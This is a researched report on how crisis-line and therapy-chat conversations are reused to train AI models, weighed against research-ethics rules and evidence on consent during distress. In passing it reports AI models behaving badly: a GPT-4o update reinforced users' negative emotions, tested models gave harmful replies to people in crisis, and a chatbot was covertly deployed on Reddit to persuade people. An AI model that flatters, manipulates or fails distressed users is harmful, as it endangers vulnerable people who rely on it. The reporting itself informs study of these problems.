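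The paper's authors may not have known about Loris. One of them, Megan Ranney, said that Crisis Text Line had not told its ethics committee about its part in creating the company. The charity had set up this committee of outside experts to judge requests for its data, but apparently did not consult them about Loris, the request that most needed their review.

The two sides still disagree about consent. Trujillo maintains that texters "must consent to the policy to use the service". Neither boyd nor Eysenbach defends that view.

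### Shout and Koko

Other helplines use Crisis Text Line's technology, including Shout, a British text service that had passed one million conversations by early 2022. When the Loris story became public, Shout told the BBC that it shared only thoroughly anonymized data with Crisis Text Line and that none of it had reached Loris. Shout's agreement let Crisis Text Line use the data only to provide and improve the platform Shout runs on. Crisis Text Line confirmed that its arrangement with Loris had not affected British users.

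Koko, an online service where people support one another, often comes up alongside these cases, but it raises a different concern. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) recounts that Koko used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to rewrite messages before they reached people seeking help, without those people's informed consent. The objection is to this undisclosed experiment and would apply even if Koko had deleted every conversation, whereas the objection to Loris concerns what happened to the records afterwards.

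Neville also interviewed Crisis Text Line volunteers, one of whom described pasting excerpts of real conversations into ChatGPT to get ideas for a reply. No board had approved this reuse. OpenAI may train on whatever a user pastes into an ordinary account with default settings. Someone who chose a human helpline to avoid confiding in a chatbot could therefore have their messages used to train one, and neither they nor the charity would know.

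### Talkspace's chatbot

Talkspace, an American company, has sold therapy by text message since 2012. It stores clients' exchanges with licensed therapists and keeps the data for its own use. Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, told an investment conference in 2025 that the company had compiled 140 million messages and 8 billion words, according to Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. That investigation was prompted by a case in which a client's former employer obtained her transcript. Cohen later told investors that the data had helped train a "therapy companion" chatbot.

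Talkspace clients agree to a privacy policy that allows the company to use their chat, audio and video communications to "develop new products". Residents of the European Union can opt out of some processing. Americans can ask the company to delete their data, but the policy gives them no similar way to opt out. Talkspace advises anyone uncomfortable with how it uses information not to use the service, so a client would have to give up their therapist to keep their conversations out of product development.

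Talkspace built its chatbot, Tee, on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes, according to *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Clinicians tested and trained the model, which launched in early June 2026. Cohen says Tee is not therapy and does not diagnose. If a conversation shows signs of serious risk, software passes it to a live clinician. Tee costs $19.99 a month after a free week. Universal Health Services, a large hospital company, has since bought Talkspace for about $835 million.

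Talkspace executives assure investors that the data is anonymized and that the company complies with the main US health privacy law, but the company did not respond to questions from Proof News. When three US senators asked about data sharing with technology firms, its chief legal officer replied in 2022 that all data related to clients' treatment was "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". That is hard to reconcile with training a product that the company says is not therapy. Few clients would take the statement to exclude de-identified records, though Talkspace might argue that these no longer count as treatment data.

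### Where the cases differ

The table compares four instances of reuse at Crisis Text Line and Talkspace. It leaves out Koko, which did not reuse old conversations.

| | Purpose | Recipient | Possible profit | What people had been told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line: counsellor training and triage | Helping later texters | The charity itself | None | Terms allowed broad use |
| Crisis Text Line: research | Studying and improving crisis support | Approved outside researchers | None for the charity | Terms allowed broad use; until July 2017, the website ruled out commercial use |
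| Crisis Text Line: Loris | Communication training, then customer service software | A for-profit company the charity had founded | Dividends or a share of revenue for the charity; returns for investors | Terms allowed broad use; the website had earlier ruled out commercial use |
| Talkspace: Tee | A paid mental health chatbot | Talkspace itself | Subscriptions, and perhaps payments from insurers and employers | The policy allowed use to "develop new products" |

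In each case the organization relied on de-identification and on terms that hardly anyone reads. The research programme and Loris had much the same data agreement, boyd says, so those safeguards cannot explain why the programme received an award and Loris received a letter from a regulator. The two cases differed in who received the conversations and for what purpose. Eysenbach cites research showing that people distrust commercial uses of their health data more than academic ones, and he calls the charity's reversal on commercial use perhaps its "cardinal mistake".

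Crisis Text Line made no profit, so actual profit mattered less than one might expect. Talkspace stands to earn far more from Tee, but Tee is also much closer to what its clients came for than customer service software is, because their words may help another distressed person. However, Tee moves toward automating some conversations, which Crisis Text Line's board refused to do with its data. When a director raised the possibility, boyd says, she insisted that people must stay at the centre of the service. Linda Michaels, a psychologist and longtime critic of Talkspace, fears that companies building such chatbots may ultimately want to replace therapists.

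Crisis Text Line broke a clear commitment on its website, and archived web pages proved it. Talkspace's privacy policy permits new products, so almost nothing the company could build would violate it. Judged only by whether it kept its promises, Talkspace looks better than Crisis Text Line, but mainly because it promised so little. A rule that organizations must keep their promises would therefore favour those that make vague ones.

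Institutions with the power to negotiate secured firmer limits. Shout's agreement allowed Crisis Text Line to use its data only to run and improve the platform. New York City, which pays Talkspace to treat teenagers, says that use of their data "for any purpose other than providing the services is prohibited". Adults who sign up for Talkspace on their own have no one to negotiate that clause for them.

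## What protections does research ethics offer, and do they reach AI companies?

Academic researchers needed an ethics board's approval to use Crisis Text Line's conversations, but Loris, which received much the same data, did not. Research ethics has detailed rules for this kind of reuse, but whether they protect someone like Maya depends on who holds her messages, who pays for the work and whether her name is still attached to them.

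### Three principles and a federal rule

From 1932 to 1972, US government doctors observed untreated syphilis in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The doctors did not tell the men they had syphilis, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. Congress then set up a commission on research ethics, whose Belmont Report (1979) named three principles.

Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and giving extra protection to those whose ability to decide is limited, for instance by illness. Beneficence means avoiding needless harm and making sure the likely benefits justify the risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so researchers should not choose people merely because they are easy to recruit or unable to refuse.

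The Common Rule (45 CFR 46), a federal regulation, turns these principles into requirements. It dates from 1991, and the current version took full effect in 2019. Its main safeguard is the institutional review board, which must approve a study before it starts. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. That rule would have kept Nancy Lublin, who ran both Crisis Text Line and Loris, from voting on a transfer between them.

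Researchers normally need each person's informed consent as well. They must give people time to think, minimize pressure on them, and begin by explaining the main reasons for and against taking part. They must also explain that people who refuse will lose nothing to which they are otherwise entitled. Google would struggle to meet that last condition, since Gemini users who refuse training lose the record of their future chats. A board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and will not harm people's rights or welfare.

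In research ethics, a vulnerable subject is a person who is less able than others to protect their own interests and is therefore owed extra safeguards. The Common Rule's examples include children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people. If a study is likely to include people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the review board may approve it only with additional safeguards. HHS has detailed rules for research on pregnant women, prisoners and children, but no equivalent rules for people in mental distress.

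Under the rule, a board also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the study's risks. A board reviewing a plan to train a chatbot on crisis conversations could therefore ask whether Maya's words might leak, but would have little basis for asking whether the finished chatbot would draw lonely people away from their friends.

### How a record leaves the system

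These protections are strongest when a researcher deals with a person directly. For existing records, HHS tells institutions to ask, in order, whether the activity is research, whether it involves a human subject, and whether an exemption applies. A no to either of the first two questions, or a yes to the third, removes most or all of the protection.

The rule defines a human subject as a living individual, so it does not cover conversations left by people who have died, such as Sophie Rottenberg's with ChatGPT. Yet suicide researchers may have the most to learn from these conversations.

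When researchers have had no contact with a person, the information must also be private and identifiable for that person to count as a human subject. Maya's conversation is private because she wrote it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect that nobody would publish it. It is identifiable only if the investigator knows who she is or could readily find out. Suppose whoever holds the conversation replaces her name with a code and agrees never to give researchers the key while she is alive. In HHS's view, researchers who receive only the coded text, and cannot readily identify her some other way, are not studying a human subject, and no board has to review the agreement.

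This test depends on whether the investigator can readily identify the person. A researcher in another state may have no ready way to work out who Maya is, even though a former colleague might recognize her at once from the text's account of the layoff and the family. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) notes that some commentators doubt the definition still protects privacy, because AI makes it easier to re-identify people. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the definition at least every four years.

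Even research on identifiable records can be exempt. Researchers may read a conversation with the name attached, provided that what they record does not readily identify the person and they do not contact her or try to re-identify her. They may also use identifiable information that is already public. Both exemptions cover children's records.

Extra safeguards for vulnerable people are a condition of a review board's approval. A study exempt from approval therefore doesn't have to include them, even if it analyzes suicidal teenagers' messages.

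A third route, broad consent, lets people agree in advance to studies that nobody has yet planned. Researchers must tell them what kinds of research may follow, what information might be used, whether it might be shared and for how long. If people won't get details of each study, researchers must also say that they might have refused some studies had they known those details. A board then carries out only a limited review.

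If a person refuses broad consent, no board can later waive consent for use of her identifiable data. Under Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations, by contrast, a safety flag can override the user's refusal. But because a refusal of broad consent is so binding, institutions have a reason not to ask for it. They can instead remove names and proceed without asking anyone.

Where relevant, the rule requires researchers to tell people that their biological samples may be used for commercial profit and whether they will share in it. It has no matching requirement for information, such as what people say or write.

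### One conversation, three holders

Suppose first that Maya had written to a chatbot run by a university team on a federal grant. Before she typed anything, the team would have needed a review board's approval and, unless the board waived it, her consent. The consent form would have had to state either that researchers might remove her name and reuse her data without asking her again, or that they would never reuse it. Under the first wording, another laboratory could later train a classifier on a copy that identified her only by a code, without asking Maya or a review board.

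Suppose instead that she had written to a hospital through its patient portal. The privacy rule of HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to hospitals. To avoid regulating the same work twice, the Common Rule exempts secondary research that the privacy rule already governs. *Recommendations on the Interpretation and Application of Exemption §_.104(d)(4), the “HIPAA Exemption”*, from SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS, describes this research as exempt from both board review and informed consent. Under HIPAA, the hospital still generally needs the patient's authorization for research, unless a review board or privacy board waives it. Someone may therefore still examine the request, but the Common Rule's requirement for additional safeguards no longer applies.

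In fact Maya wrote to an AI company. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't apply to a company spending its own money on its own chatbot. Such a company can keep her full conversation, with her account attached, and train on it without an outside board's approval.

| | University with a federal grant | Hospital | AI company using its own money |
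|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Applies | Exempts research that HIPAA governs | Does not apply |
| Outside check on research with identifiable text | Review board, unless exempt | Review board or privacy board, if the hospital seeks a waiver | None required |
| Permission from the person | Informed consent, unless waived or exempt | Authorization, unless waived | Whatever the terms provide |
| Extra safeguards for vulnerable people | A condition of board approval | None from the Common Rule | None from the Common Rule |

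Human-subject rules can still apply to some companies. A company that tests a chatbot as a medical device may come under the Food and Drug Administration's separate rules, and one that works with a federally funded university may take on duties through the partnership. But HHS does not count supplying coded data alone as taking part in research. If an AI company gave a university coded conversations and kept the key linking them to users, and its staff did not help with the analysis or writing, neither side would be doing human-subjects research.

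The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers consider whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers use identifiable information to develop AI. Narrowing the rule's exemptions would help people whose conversations a university or hospital holds, but not most users of ChatGPT or Claude, because the rule doesn't cover the privately funded companies that run them.

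### Research or product improvement?

Even a company that receives federal money could argue that it is only improving its product, not doing research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. Adjusting one chatbot so that it gives better answers may not qualify. Publishing a study of how chatbots affect distressed people probably would, and a single project can do both.

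A Facebook experiment shows how little this distinction can mean to users. For a week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. For one group it hid some posts that contained positive words, and for another it hid some that contained negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote less positively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positively, though the difference was only on the order of one word in a thousand.

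The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the academics had seen only the results. After a public outcry, the journal printed an expression of concern, in which it accepted that the Common Rule did not bind a private company but said that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

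Some of the study's defenders pointed out that Facebook adjusted its feeds all the time, and that punishing the one test it published would teach companies to keep their results secret. They were right that a user whose feed turned gloomier for a week was affected in the same way whether the results went to a journal or to a product manager. But that makes it hard to justify protecting people only when a company plans to publish.

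Training an AI model on Maya's old conversation is closer to a study of records than to the Facebook experiment, because Facebook changed what people saw and training doesn't change the conversation. Releasing a new model is more like the experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of spring 2025 reinforced some users' negative emotions before the company withdrew it, and no research rule required a board to review it first.

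Board review would not settle every ethical question. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) points out that an experiment can meet the formal requirements and still violate ethical norms. He cites cases where the expectations of researchers and the people they study clashed, including the Crisis Text Line affair and an experiment on the discussion site Reddit. In the Reddit experiment, researchers secretly deployed a chatbot to see how well it could persuade people. When the forum's moderators found out, they asked the university for an apology and asked that the results not be published.

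### How AI researchers use the exemption

University researchers who test chatbots often avoid a full ethics review by working with public data. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) examined how five AI models respond to people in crisis. The researchers collected more than 239,000 messages from 12 datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and selected 2,252 of them. The best model gave harmful replies to 1.2% of messages about self-harm, and the worst to 17.5%.

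In their ethics statement, they explain that the messages were public, that the original providers had de-identified or anonymized them, and that the team had recruited no participants. They conclude that, under "typical institutional policies", this was not human-subjects research and did not need a board's approval, and that informed consent "was not applicable".

That reasoning matches the American rule, even though the team worked in Spain, Britain and the Czech Republic. The researchers also took precautions that the rule would not have required, treating all the text as sensitive, not trying to identify anyone and reporting their results in aggregate. Their findings could help protect people, and it is hard to see how the study by itself exposed anyone further.

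In its statement, the team relies on whoever uploaded each dataset to have removed identifying details, and does not say whether the people who wrote the messages had agreed to publication. Some of the messages may not have been written by people, since two of the datasets the team cites have "synthetic" in their names. But if someone carelessly uploads messages that real people wrote, any number of later studies can use them and truthfully describe the data as public. HHS recommends that investigators not decide for themselves that a study of coded data involves no human subjects. The team's statement does not cite a decision by any board.

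Some public data is collected with permission. The creators of WildChat, a research collection of real, anonymized conversations with ChatGPT, offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for explicit permission to collect their chats. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, searched 3.2 million WildChat messages to build a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. The test, released publicly in May 2026, contains 322 opening messages from real users and 647 rewritten ones. The exemption for public data applies whether or not anyone asked for permission, so researchers who care about permission have to check for it themselves.

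### What the international codes ask for

Doctors and scientists have written codes that, at least on paper, apply more broadly than the Common Rule. The best known is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organizations, adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024. It calls for consent to the foreseeable reuse of identifiable or re-identifiable data. If it is impractical to get consent for a study of stored data, an ethics committee must approve it.

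The Declaration of Helsinki covers medical research. Its companion, the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016), covers reusable collections of health data and applies to any use beyond the patient's own care. The association explains on its page about the declaration that the main risks may come from commercial, administrative or political use, which a code limited to research would not have covered.

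Under the Declaration of Taipei, consent to multiple and indefinite uses is valid only if people have been told the purpose of the database, the risks, who may have access, how their privacy is protected and, where relevant, the plans for commercial use. They must also be told that once their data is no longer identifiable, they may be unable to find out what happens to it or to withdraw it. An independent ethics committee must approve both the database and its uses. The pop-up in which Anthropic asked Claude users to accept its new terms would fall well short of these requirements.

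One clause directly relevant to a crisis covers people who lacked the capacity to consent when their data was collected. If they regain it, the database's keepers should make reasonable efforts to ask them whether they may keep using the data. A chatbot company could do this by messaging Maya a few days later to ask whether it may keep the conversation for training.

The Declaration of Taipei lets people withdraw their identifiable data at any time, but the withdrawal applies only to future use. Anthropic's refusal to remove a user's data from models it has already trained is compatible with that.

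The third code is the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016) explains that the council widened the code's scope from biomedical to health-related research because the older term would not have covered research on health data. CIOMS accepts an opt-out for research on records from ordinary medical care, provided that patients know about the reuse and have a real chance to object. An opt-out default can therefore be ethical if people know about it, but most chatbot users probably do not know that a thumbs-up can override their settings.

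None of these codes is legally binding on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Declaration of Taipei addresses doctors and only encourages others to adopt its principles. It is unclear whether a general chatbot's logs count as a health database, although a file of conversations flagged for suicidal thinking closely resembles one. The World Medical Association has been revising the declaration since April 2025, with expert meetings scheduled up to September 2026, and could settle this question.

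Pendse, Stapleton and colleagues (2024) write in *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* that research boards consider consent before a study begins, while commercial mental health services have often considered it only after someone was harmed and went to court. They want services to adopt affirmative consent, which is voluntary, informed, specific, reversible and not burdensome to give or refuse.

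### Who counts as vulnerable?

The Common Rule's examples of vulnerability are mostly kinds of people, such as children, prisoners and the poor. Listing groups lets a review board check in advance whether a study will recruit from one of them, and makes it hard for a researcher to argue that the protection doesn't apply in a particular case.

A newer view is that vulnerability depends on a person's situation. The philosopher Florencia Luna argued in 2009 that it comes in layers, which circumstances can add or remove, and that a fixed label hides this. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki partly reflects this view, stating that the factors behind vulnerability may be fixed or may depend on context and change over time. PREPARED, a European research ethics project that followed the revision, objected to wording that offered protection to "some" people in vulnerable situations, arguing that everyone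 in such a situation should have it. Applied too broadly, though, this view could classify nearly everyone as vulnerable and leave boards unable to set priorities.

Group labels have also served as a reason not to listen to people. Pendse and colleagues trace this back to the asylums of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, whose staff collected data about patients without asking them because they believed patients lacked the mental capacity to contribute it voluntarily. The US census of 1840 had the head of each household report how many of its members were "insane". Sigmund Freud did not ask his patients either, because he thought they might never have spoken to him if they had known he might use their admissions for science.

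Freud's reason should worry anyone who collects crisis conversations. If people confide in a chatbot only because they don't know what might happen to their words, a company cannot treat those conversations as freely offered.

Maya's case shows why the situational view suits chatbots better. When she opened the app, she was an adult with a phone and a lost job, and no list of vulnerable groups would have clearly included her. By the time she wrote that she wanted to die, she was alone in the middle of the night with a program that answered kindly. A week later she might be able to protect her own interests. A board that judged ChatGPT's users as a population would see mostly people asking about recipes and spreadsheets, and could overlook users in her situation.

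Protection should therefore apply to the conversation as well as the account. Maya gave permission when she signed up, before she was distressed, so it should not automatically cover what she wrote during her distress. If a safety flag is raised, the company could, for instance, hold the conversation back from training until she has had a chance to decide. Because flags miss some people, companies would need other safeguards too.

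The company also controls parts of the situation, including how private the chat feels, whether the training setting is on by default, and when to ask for permission. A rule based on groups would direct attention to what is wrong with Maya, while a situational rule would also lead the company to change those conditions.

### The cost of leaving people out

The simplest protection would be to leave distressed users out of research and training altogether, but medical researchers came to regret similar exclusions of several other groups.

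In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration advised drug makers to exclude most women who could become pregnant from early trials. It reversed the policy in 1993. Meanwhile, women took many drugs that had been tested mainly on men. In 2013, after the sleeping pill zolpidem had been on sale for about two decades, the agency halved the recommended dose for women because they clear the drug more slowly and the old dose could impair their driving the next morning. Antidepressant trials have commonly excluded people at high risk of suicide, so doctors have had less evidence about some of the patients who most need treatment.

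*Ethical Guidelines for Human Research Revised*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes CIOMS as acknowledging that excluding potentially vulnerable groups "in many cases has resulted in a poor evidence base". CIOMS revised its guidelines partly for this reason. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should now weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion.

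Chatbots can fail people in the same way. In one test by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, a message mentioned a finished farewell letter and asked what else to do "before I'm gone". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, replied as if the user were leaving a job, with a checklist that included returning company property. If developers removed every ambiguous message like this from a model's training data, the model might keep making such mistakes, which would harm the people it misunderstood. Real conversations may not be the best remedy, though, because clinicians could also write examples.

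The Declaration of Helsinki also requires that research with people in particularly vulnerable situations respond to their own health needs, and that they stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if the research can't be done with a less vulnerable group, or if excluding them would deepen their disadvantage. Training a classifier to recognize suicidal thinking could meet these conditions, but developing Loris's customer service software could not. General training is harder to judge because the same training run that improves a chatbot's answers to Maya also teaches it to write advertisements.

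The history of exclusion also gives companies only limited support. It is a reason to include distressed people in the work, but the reformers who opened drug trials to women did not propose enrolling them without their knowledge. Women who joined still had to give informed consent, and a board still had to review the trial.

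## Can a person in crisis consent to this use?

Maya could have agreed to the reuse of her conversation either before her crisis or during it. She might have accepted the chatbot's terms in March, when she opened an account to get help with a spreadsheet, and then in October written that she wanted to die. Or new terms might have appeared during the October conversation, with a button to accept them.

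Consent is valid only if the person receives the relevant information, understands it, has the mental capacity to decide, and is free to refuse. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011), which covers trials of drugs and medical devices, also requires time to think and as little pressure as possible, as does the Common Rule. Maya's March acceptance falls short mainly on information. If she accepted in October, she would also have no time to think, and her capacity to decide would be open to question.

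### Information and understanding

In March the company told Maya in its terms that it might use her chats to improve its models. It did not say whether that included crisis conversations, and she had no reason to ask because she was thinking about spreadsheets. She also could not have guessed every way a company might use chats to improve a model. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, trained a model on up to 160,000 anonymized sessions to write like Ash's users. The company can then test its chatbot on this model instead of on real people. That purpose is sensible, but a user who agreed to help improve a service might not expect the company to train a model to write like her.

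The argument that users of free services implicitly accept this use in return fails when they don't know about it, and hardly anyone reads the terms. It also fails for Anthropic's paying subscribers, whose chats the company trains on by default too. Eysenbach, who reports the argument, suggests that people may already expect less privacy now that AI companies' software gathers so much of the internet.

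In October, Maya would see the terms while writing about dying, and she would probably press whichever button closed them. If the screen worked like Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, the company couldn't tell a user who agreed to training from one who never saw the switch. Pressing "Accept" on such a screen is weak evidence of consent from anyone, and weaker from someone in Maya's state.

### How distress affects capacity

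Distress does not by itself make a person incapable of deciding. Capacity is specific to each decision, so someone may be able to make one decision but not another on the same day. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, describe the four abilities that assessors usually look for: expressing a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, and reasoning with it. Researchers often measure these abilities with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tools for treatment (MacCAT-T) and research (MacCAT-CR), which are structured interviews in which an interviewer explains a decision and scores the person's answers.

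In the study closest to data reuse, *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018) used both tools with 84 psychiatric inpatients in London who had schizophrenia or a related psychosis. The research decision was whether to join a biobank, which would link their blood or saliva to their medical data for future studies and would not benefit them. Of these patients, 51% had the capacity to make that decision, but only 31% had the capacity to decide about their own treatment. Disorganized thinking and poor short-term memory had the largest effect on capacity to make the research decision, probably because it involved new information, and hallucinations had no effect.

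People with depression have mostly shown good capacity to consent to research. Hindmarch and colleagues found two studies of this. In one, 26 female outpatients averaged 23 points out of 26 for understanding and 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation, although a small subgroup scored poorly on appreciation and reasoning. In the other, 20 inpatients with severe depression tended to score in the highest range on every ability, even when the proposed study was risky. Treatment decisions were harder. In a third study, clinicians judged that 31% of 67 depressed inpatients lacked the capacity to make them.

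A more recent French study is less reassuring. Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023), in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, gave the MacCAT-T to 60 depressed inpatients and found impaired understanding in 60%, impaired reasoning in 53% and impaired appreciation in 30%. The 33 who had ever attempted suicide scored lower than the others, and the gap in appreciation and reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of depression. However, the test concerned a decision about treatment, and the attempts could have been years earlier. The researchers also obtained written consent from all 60 patients, which assumes that people who struggle with a treatment decision can still agree to an interview.

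In *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* (2019), Nugent, Ballard and two colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health conclude that many suicidal people can consent to research. They know of no evidence to justify excluding suicidal people as a group, but they recommend checking capacity. They concede that the available data come from psychiatric patients in general. They also suggest that a lower standard of capacity may be enough when a study could help the participant. That argument doesn't apply to training on Maya's conversation, which offers her no treatment.

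None of these studies tested people alone with a phone at the worst point of a crisis, and the people they did test had an interviewer to explain the choice. A safety flag can't show whether a user is able to consent, because a classifier built to detect suicidal thinking doesn't measure whether someone can follow an explanation. *Increasing participation of people with thought disorder in clinical research* recommends a five-to-ten-minute test of capacity when a researcher suspects impairment. But a chatbot that quizzed Maya about data policy at 1:40 a.m. would get in the way of helping her.

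Even a person who passes such a test may not care what happens to her. Hindmarch and colleagues summarize a 1997 argument by the bioethicist Carl Elliott that severely depressed people may fully understand a risk and still be indifferent to it. Maya might understand that a stranger could read her words, but she might not care because she doesn't expect to be alive. A month later she might mind very much. This is probably the best reason to distrust a yes given during a crisis.

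Spencer and colleagues explain that researchers always respect a person's objection to taking part, even if the person lacks the capacity to consent. By that standard, a distressed user's refusal should stand however unwell she is. Anthropic's exception for flagged conversations does not meet this standard, because it can override even a refusal she made while well.

### Whether asking does harm

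A company might hesitate to raise the subject with a suicidal user for fear of making things worse. Ethics boards have had the same fear about suicide research, but the evidence is mostly against it. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found that exposure to questions and other material about suicide slightly reduced suicidal thoughts (by 0.13 standard deviations) and was associated with lower odds of suicidal behavior (odds ratio 0.71). *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm.

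Averages can hide people who react badly. For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly answered surveys about their suicidal thoughts over a long period. Some said the prompts occasionally triggered or intensified those thoughts, though the researchers found no evidence that the prompts led to suicidal acts.

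These findings suggest that a company could ask Maya about her conversation, if it did so carefully and not too often. They aren't evidence that training on it without telling her is harmless, because the participants knew they were in a study.

### When help depends on saying yes

Three-quarters of the patients in the London study were legally detained in hospital, but detention was not associated with lacking the capacity to decide about the biobank. The biobank was separate from their treatment, so they could refuse to take part without losing care.

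A woman hiding from a violent husband might ask a chatbot where she can go and have to accept new terms before it will answer. She is thinking clearly enough to pass a capacity test and may even understand what she is agreeing to, but she will press "Accept" because she needs the answer. Crisis Text Line puts texters in much the same position by requiring them to accept its policy in order to use the service.

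A company can fairly answer a charge of coercion by saying that it has threatened nobody and that a person in crisis can use a different chatbot or call a helpline. But that person has little time to compare services, and the main chatbots all train on chats by default. However, ChatGPT and Claude let people refuse training and keep using the service, so the pressure on their users comes from the timing and design of the request. A company can remove that pressure by helping first and asking later, on a separate screen.

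Unclear rules may also make the help worse. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had used suicide hotlines said they could not be honest about how suicidal they were. A core reason was that the hotlines had not made clear when they would send emergency services without the caller's agreement. People who are unsure what a company will do with their words might hold back in the same way.

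### The emergency exception

Emergency doctors face a harder version of this problem, because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot consent and will die if treatment waits. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration created a rule, 21 CFR 50.24, that allows some emergency research without consent (current text in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*). *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes a recent trial under this rule that compared sedatives for patients who needed a breathing tube.

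The exception applies to trials that the agency regulates, so an AI company could not simply invoke it to train a general chatbot. It is still useful for testing the argument that a crisis excuses a company from asking for consent. A review board must find that every condition holds, and a physician with no other part in the study must agree.

| Condition | How it applies to training on crisis conversations | Result |
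|---|---|---|
| Participants' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and research is needed | Some users are in danger and proven treatments for acute suicide risk are scarce, but many flagged users are in no danger | Met for some |
| Their medical condition prevents them from consenting | Many distressed people can decide, and others will be able to later | Fails for most |
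| The intervention cannot wait for a legal representative's consent | Training can wait for weeks | Fails |
| Nobody could reasonably identify participants in advance | A company cannot predict who will have a crisis, though it could ask every user | Partly met |
| Participants themselves may benefit directly, and the risks are reasonable | Any benefit goes mainly to later users | Fails |
| The research is impracticable without the waiver | A company could ask afterwards, though it would get fewer conversations | Doubtful |
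| Researchers define the time available for treatment and try to reach a representative within it | Training treats nobody, so there is no such period | Fails |
| A board approves consent procedures for cases where asking is feasible, and relatives get a chance to object | A company could set up a board, but calling relatives might expose what the user had hidden from them | Possible in part |
| Researchers consult the community, publish their plans and results, and set up independent monitoring | A company could do all of this | Possible |
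| Participants learn of their inclusion as soon as feasible and may leave without penalty | A company can message the user, but cannot take her words out of a finished model | Possible in part |

Any one of the failures would rule out the exception. *Conducting Research in Disease Outbreaks* reaches the same conclusion about epidemics, explaining that the exception covers patients who need immediate treatment, not all research done during an emergency. A live test of a new way to answer suicidal users would come closer to qualifying, since those users might benefit at once, but the company would still have to show that the users could not consent.

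Emergency researchers who skip consent also take on heavy duties in return, and AI companies could adopt some of these voluntarily. A company could consult people who have been suicidal and tell users afterwards what the company did. However, *Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* warns that consultation is not a proxy for consent and cannot make an unethical study ethical.

### Choosing when to ask

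With advance consent, a person agrees now to something she may be unable to decide about later. According to *Navigating ethical challenges of conducting randomized clinical trials on COVID-19*, researchers have used advance consent mainly for progressive diseases such as dementia. Emergencies are harder to foresee, but researchers can approach people with known risk factors beforehand.

Accepting a chatbot's terms is a crude form of advance consent. It would be better for the company to ask users separately, when they are not in crisis, whether it may train on what they write if they ever are. Someone who has been suicidal before may have a firm answer, but Maya, who had not been, might have answered without much thought.

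Pendse and colleagues' 2024 proposal for "consent-forward" digital mental health builds on the psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which people state how they want to be treated in a future crisis. The digital version would be stored on a person's phone and would also record which data she is willing to share. Apps would ask for it before she started using them, and would collect no data from anyone who did not have one. If she later changed her mind, services would have to apply the change to data they already held. The proposal would also let groups of users decide together who may use their data, and perhaps be paid for it.

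This proposal goes much further than a switch in a settings menu, and its default would have protected Maya. The default would also deprive developers of conversations with people in their first crisis, few of whom would have written a directive. Pendse and colleagues based the proposal partly on their own experiences of mental health care. They present it as a starting point and call for research on what a standard directive should contain.

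Asking for consent after the crisis doesn't require foresight, and psychiatric researchers already do something similar. In the trial that *Sustaining remission of psychotic depression* describes, people without capacity could join the first phase if they were willing and a surrogate consented. They could enter the randomized phase only once they had recovered enough to consent for themselves. *SUCCEED Africa*, the plan for a psychosis study in four countries, lets participants who regain capacity give or withdraw their own consent.

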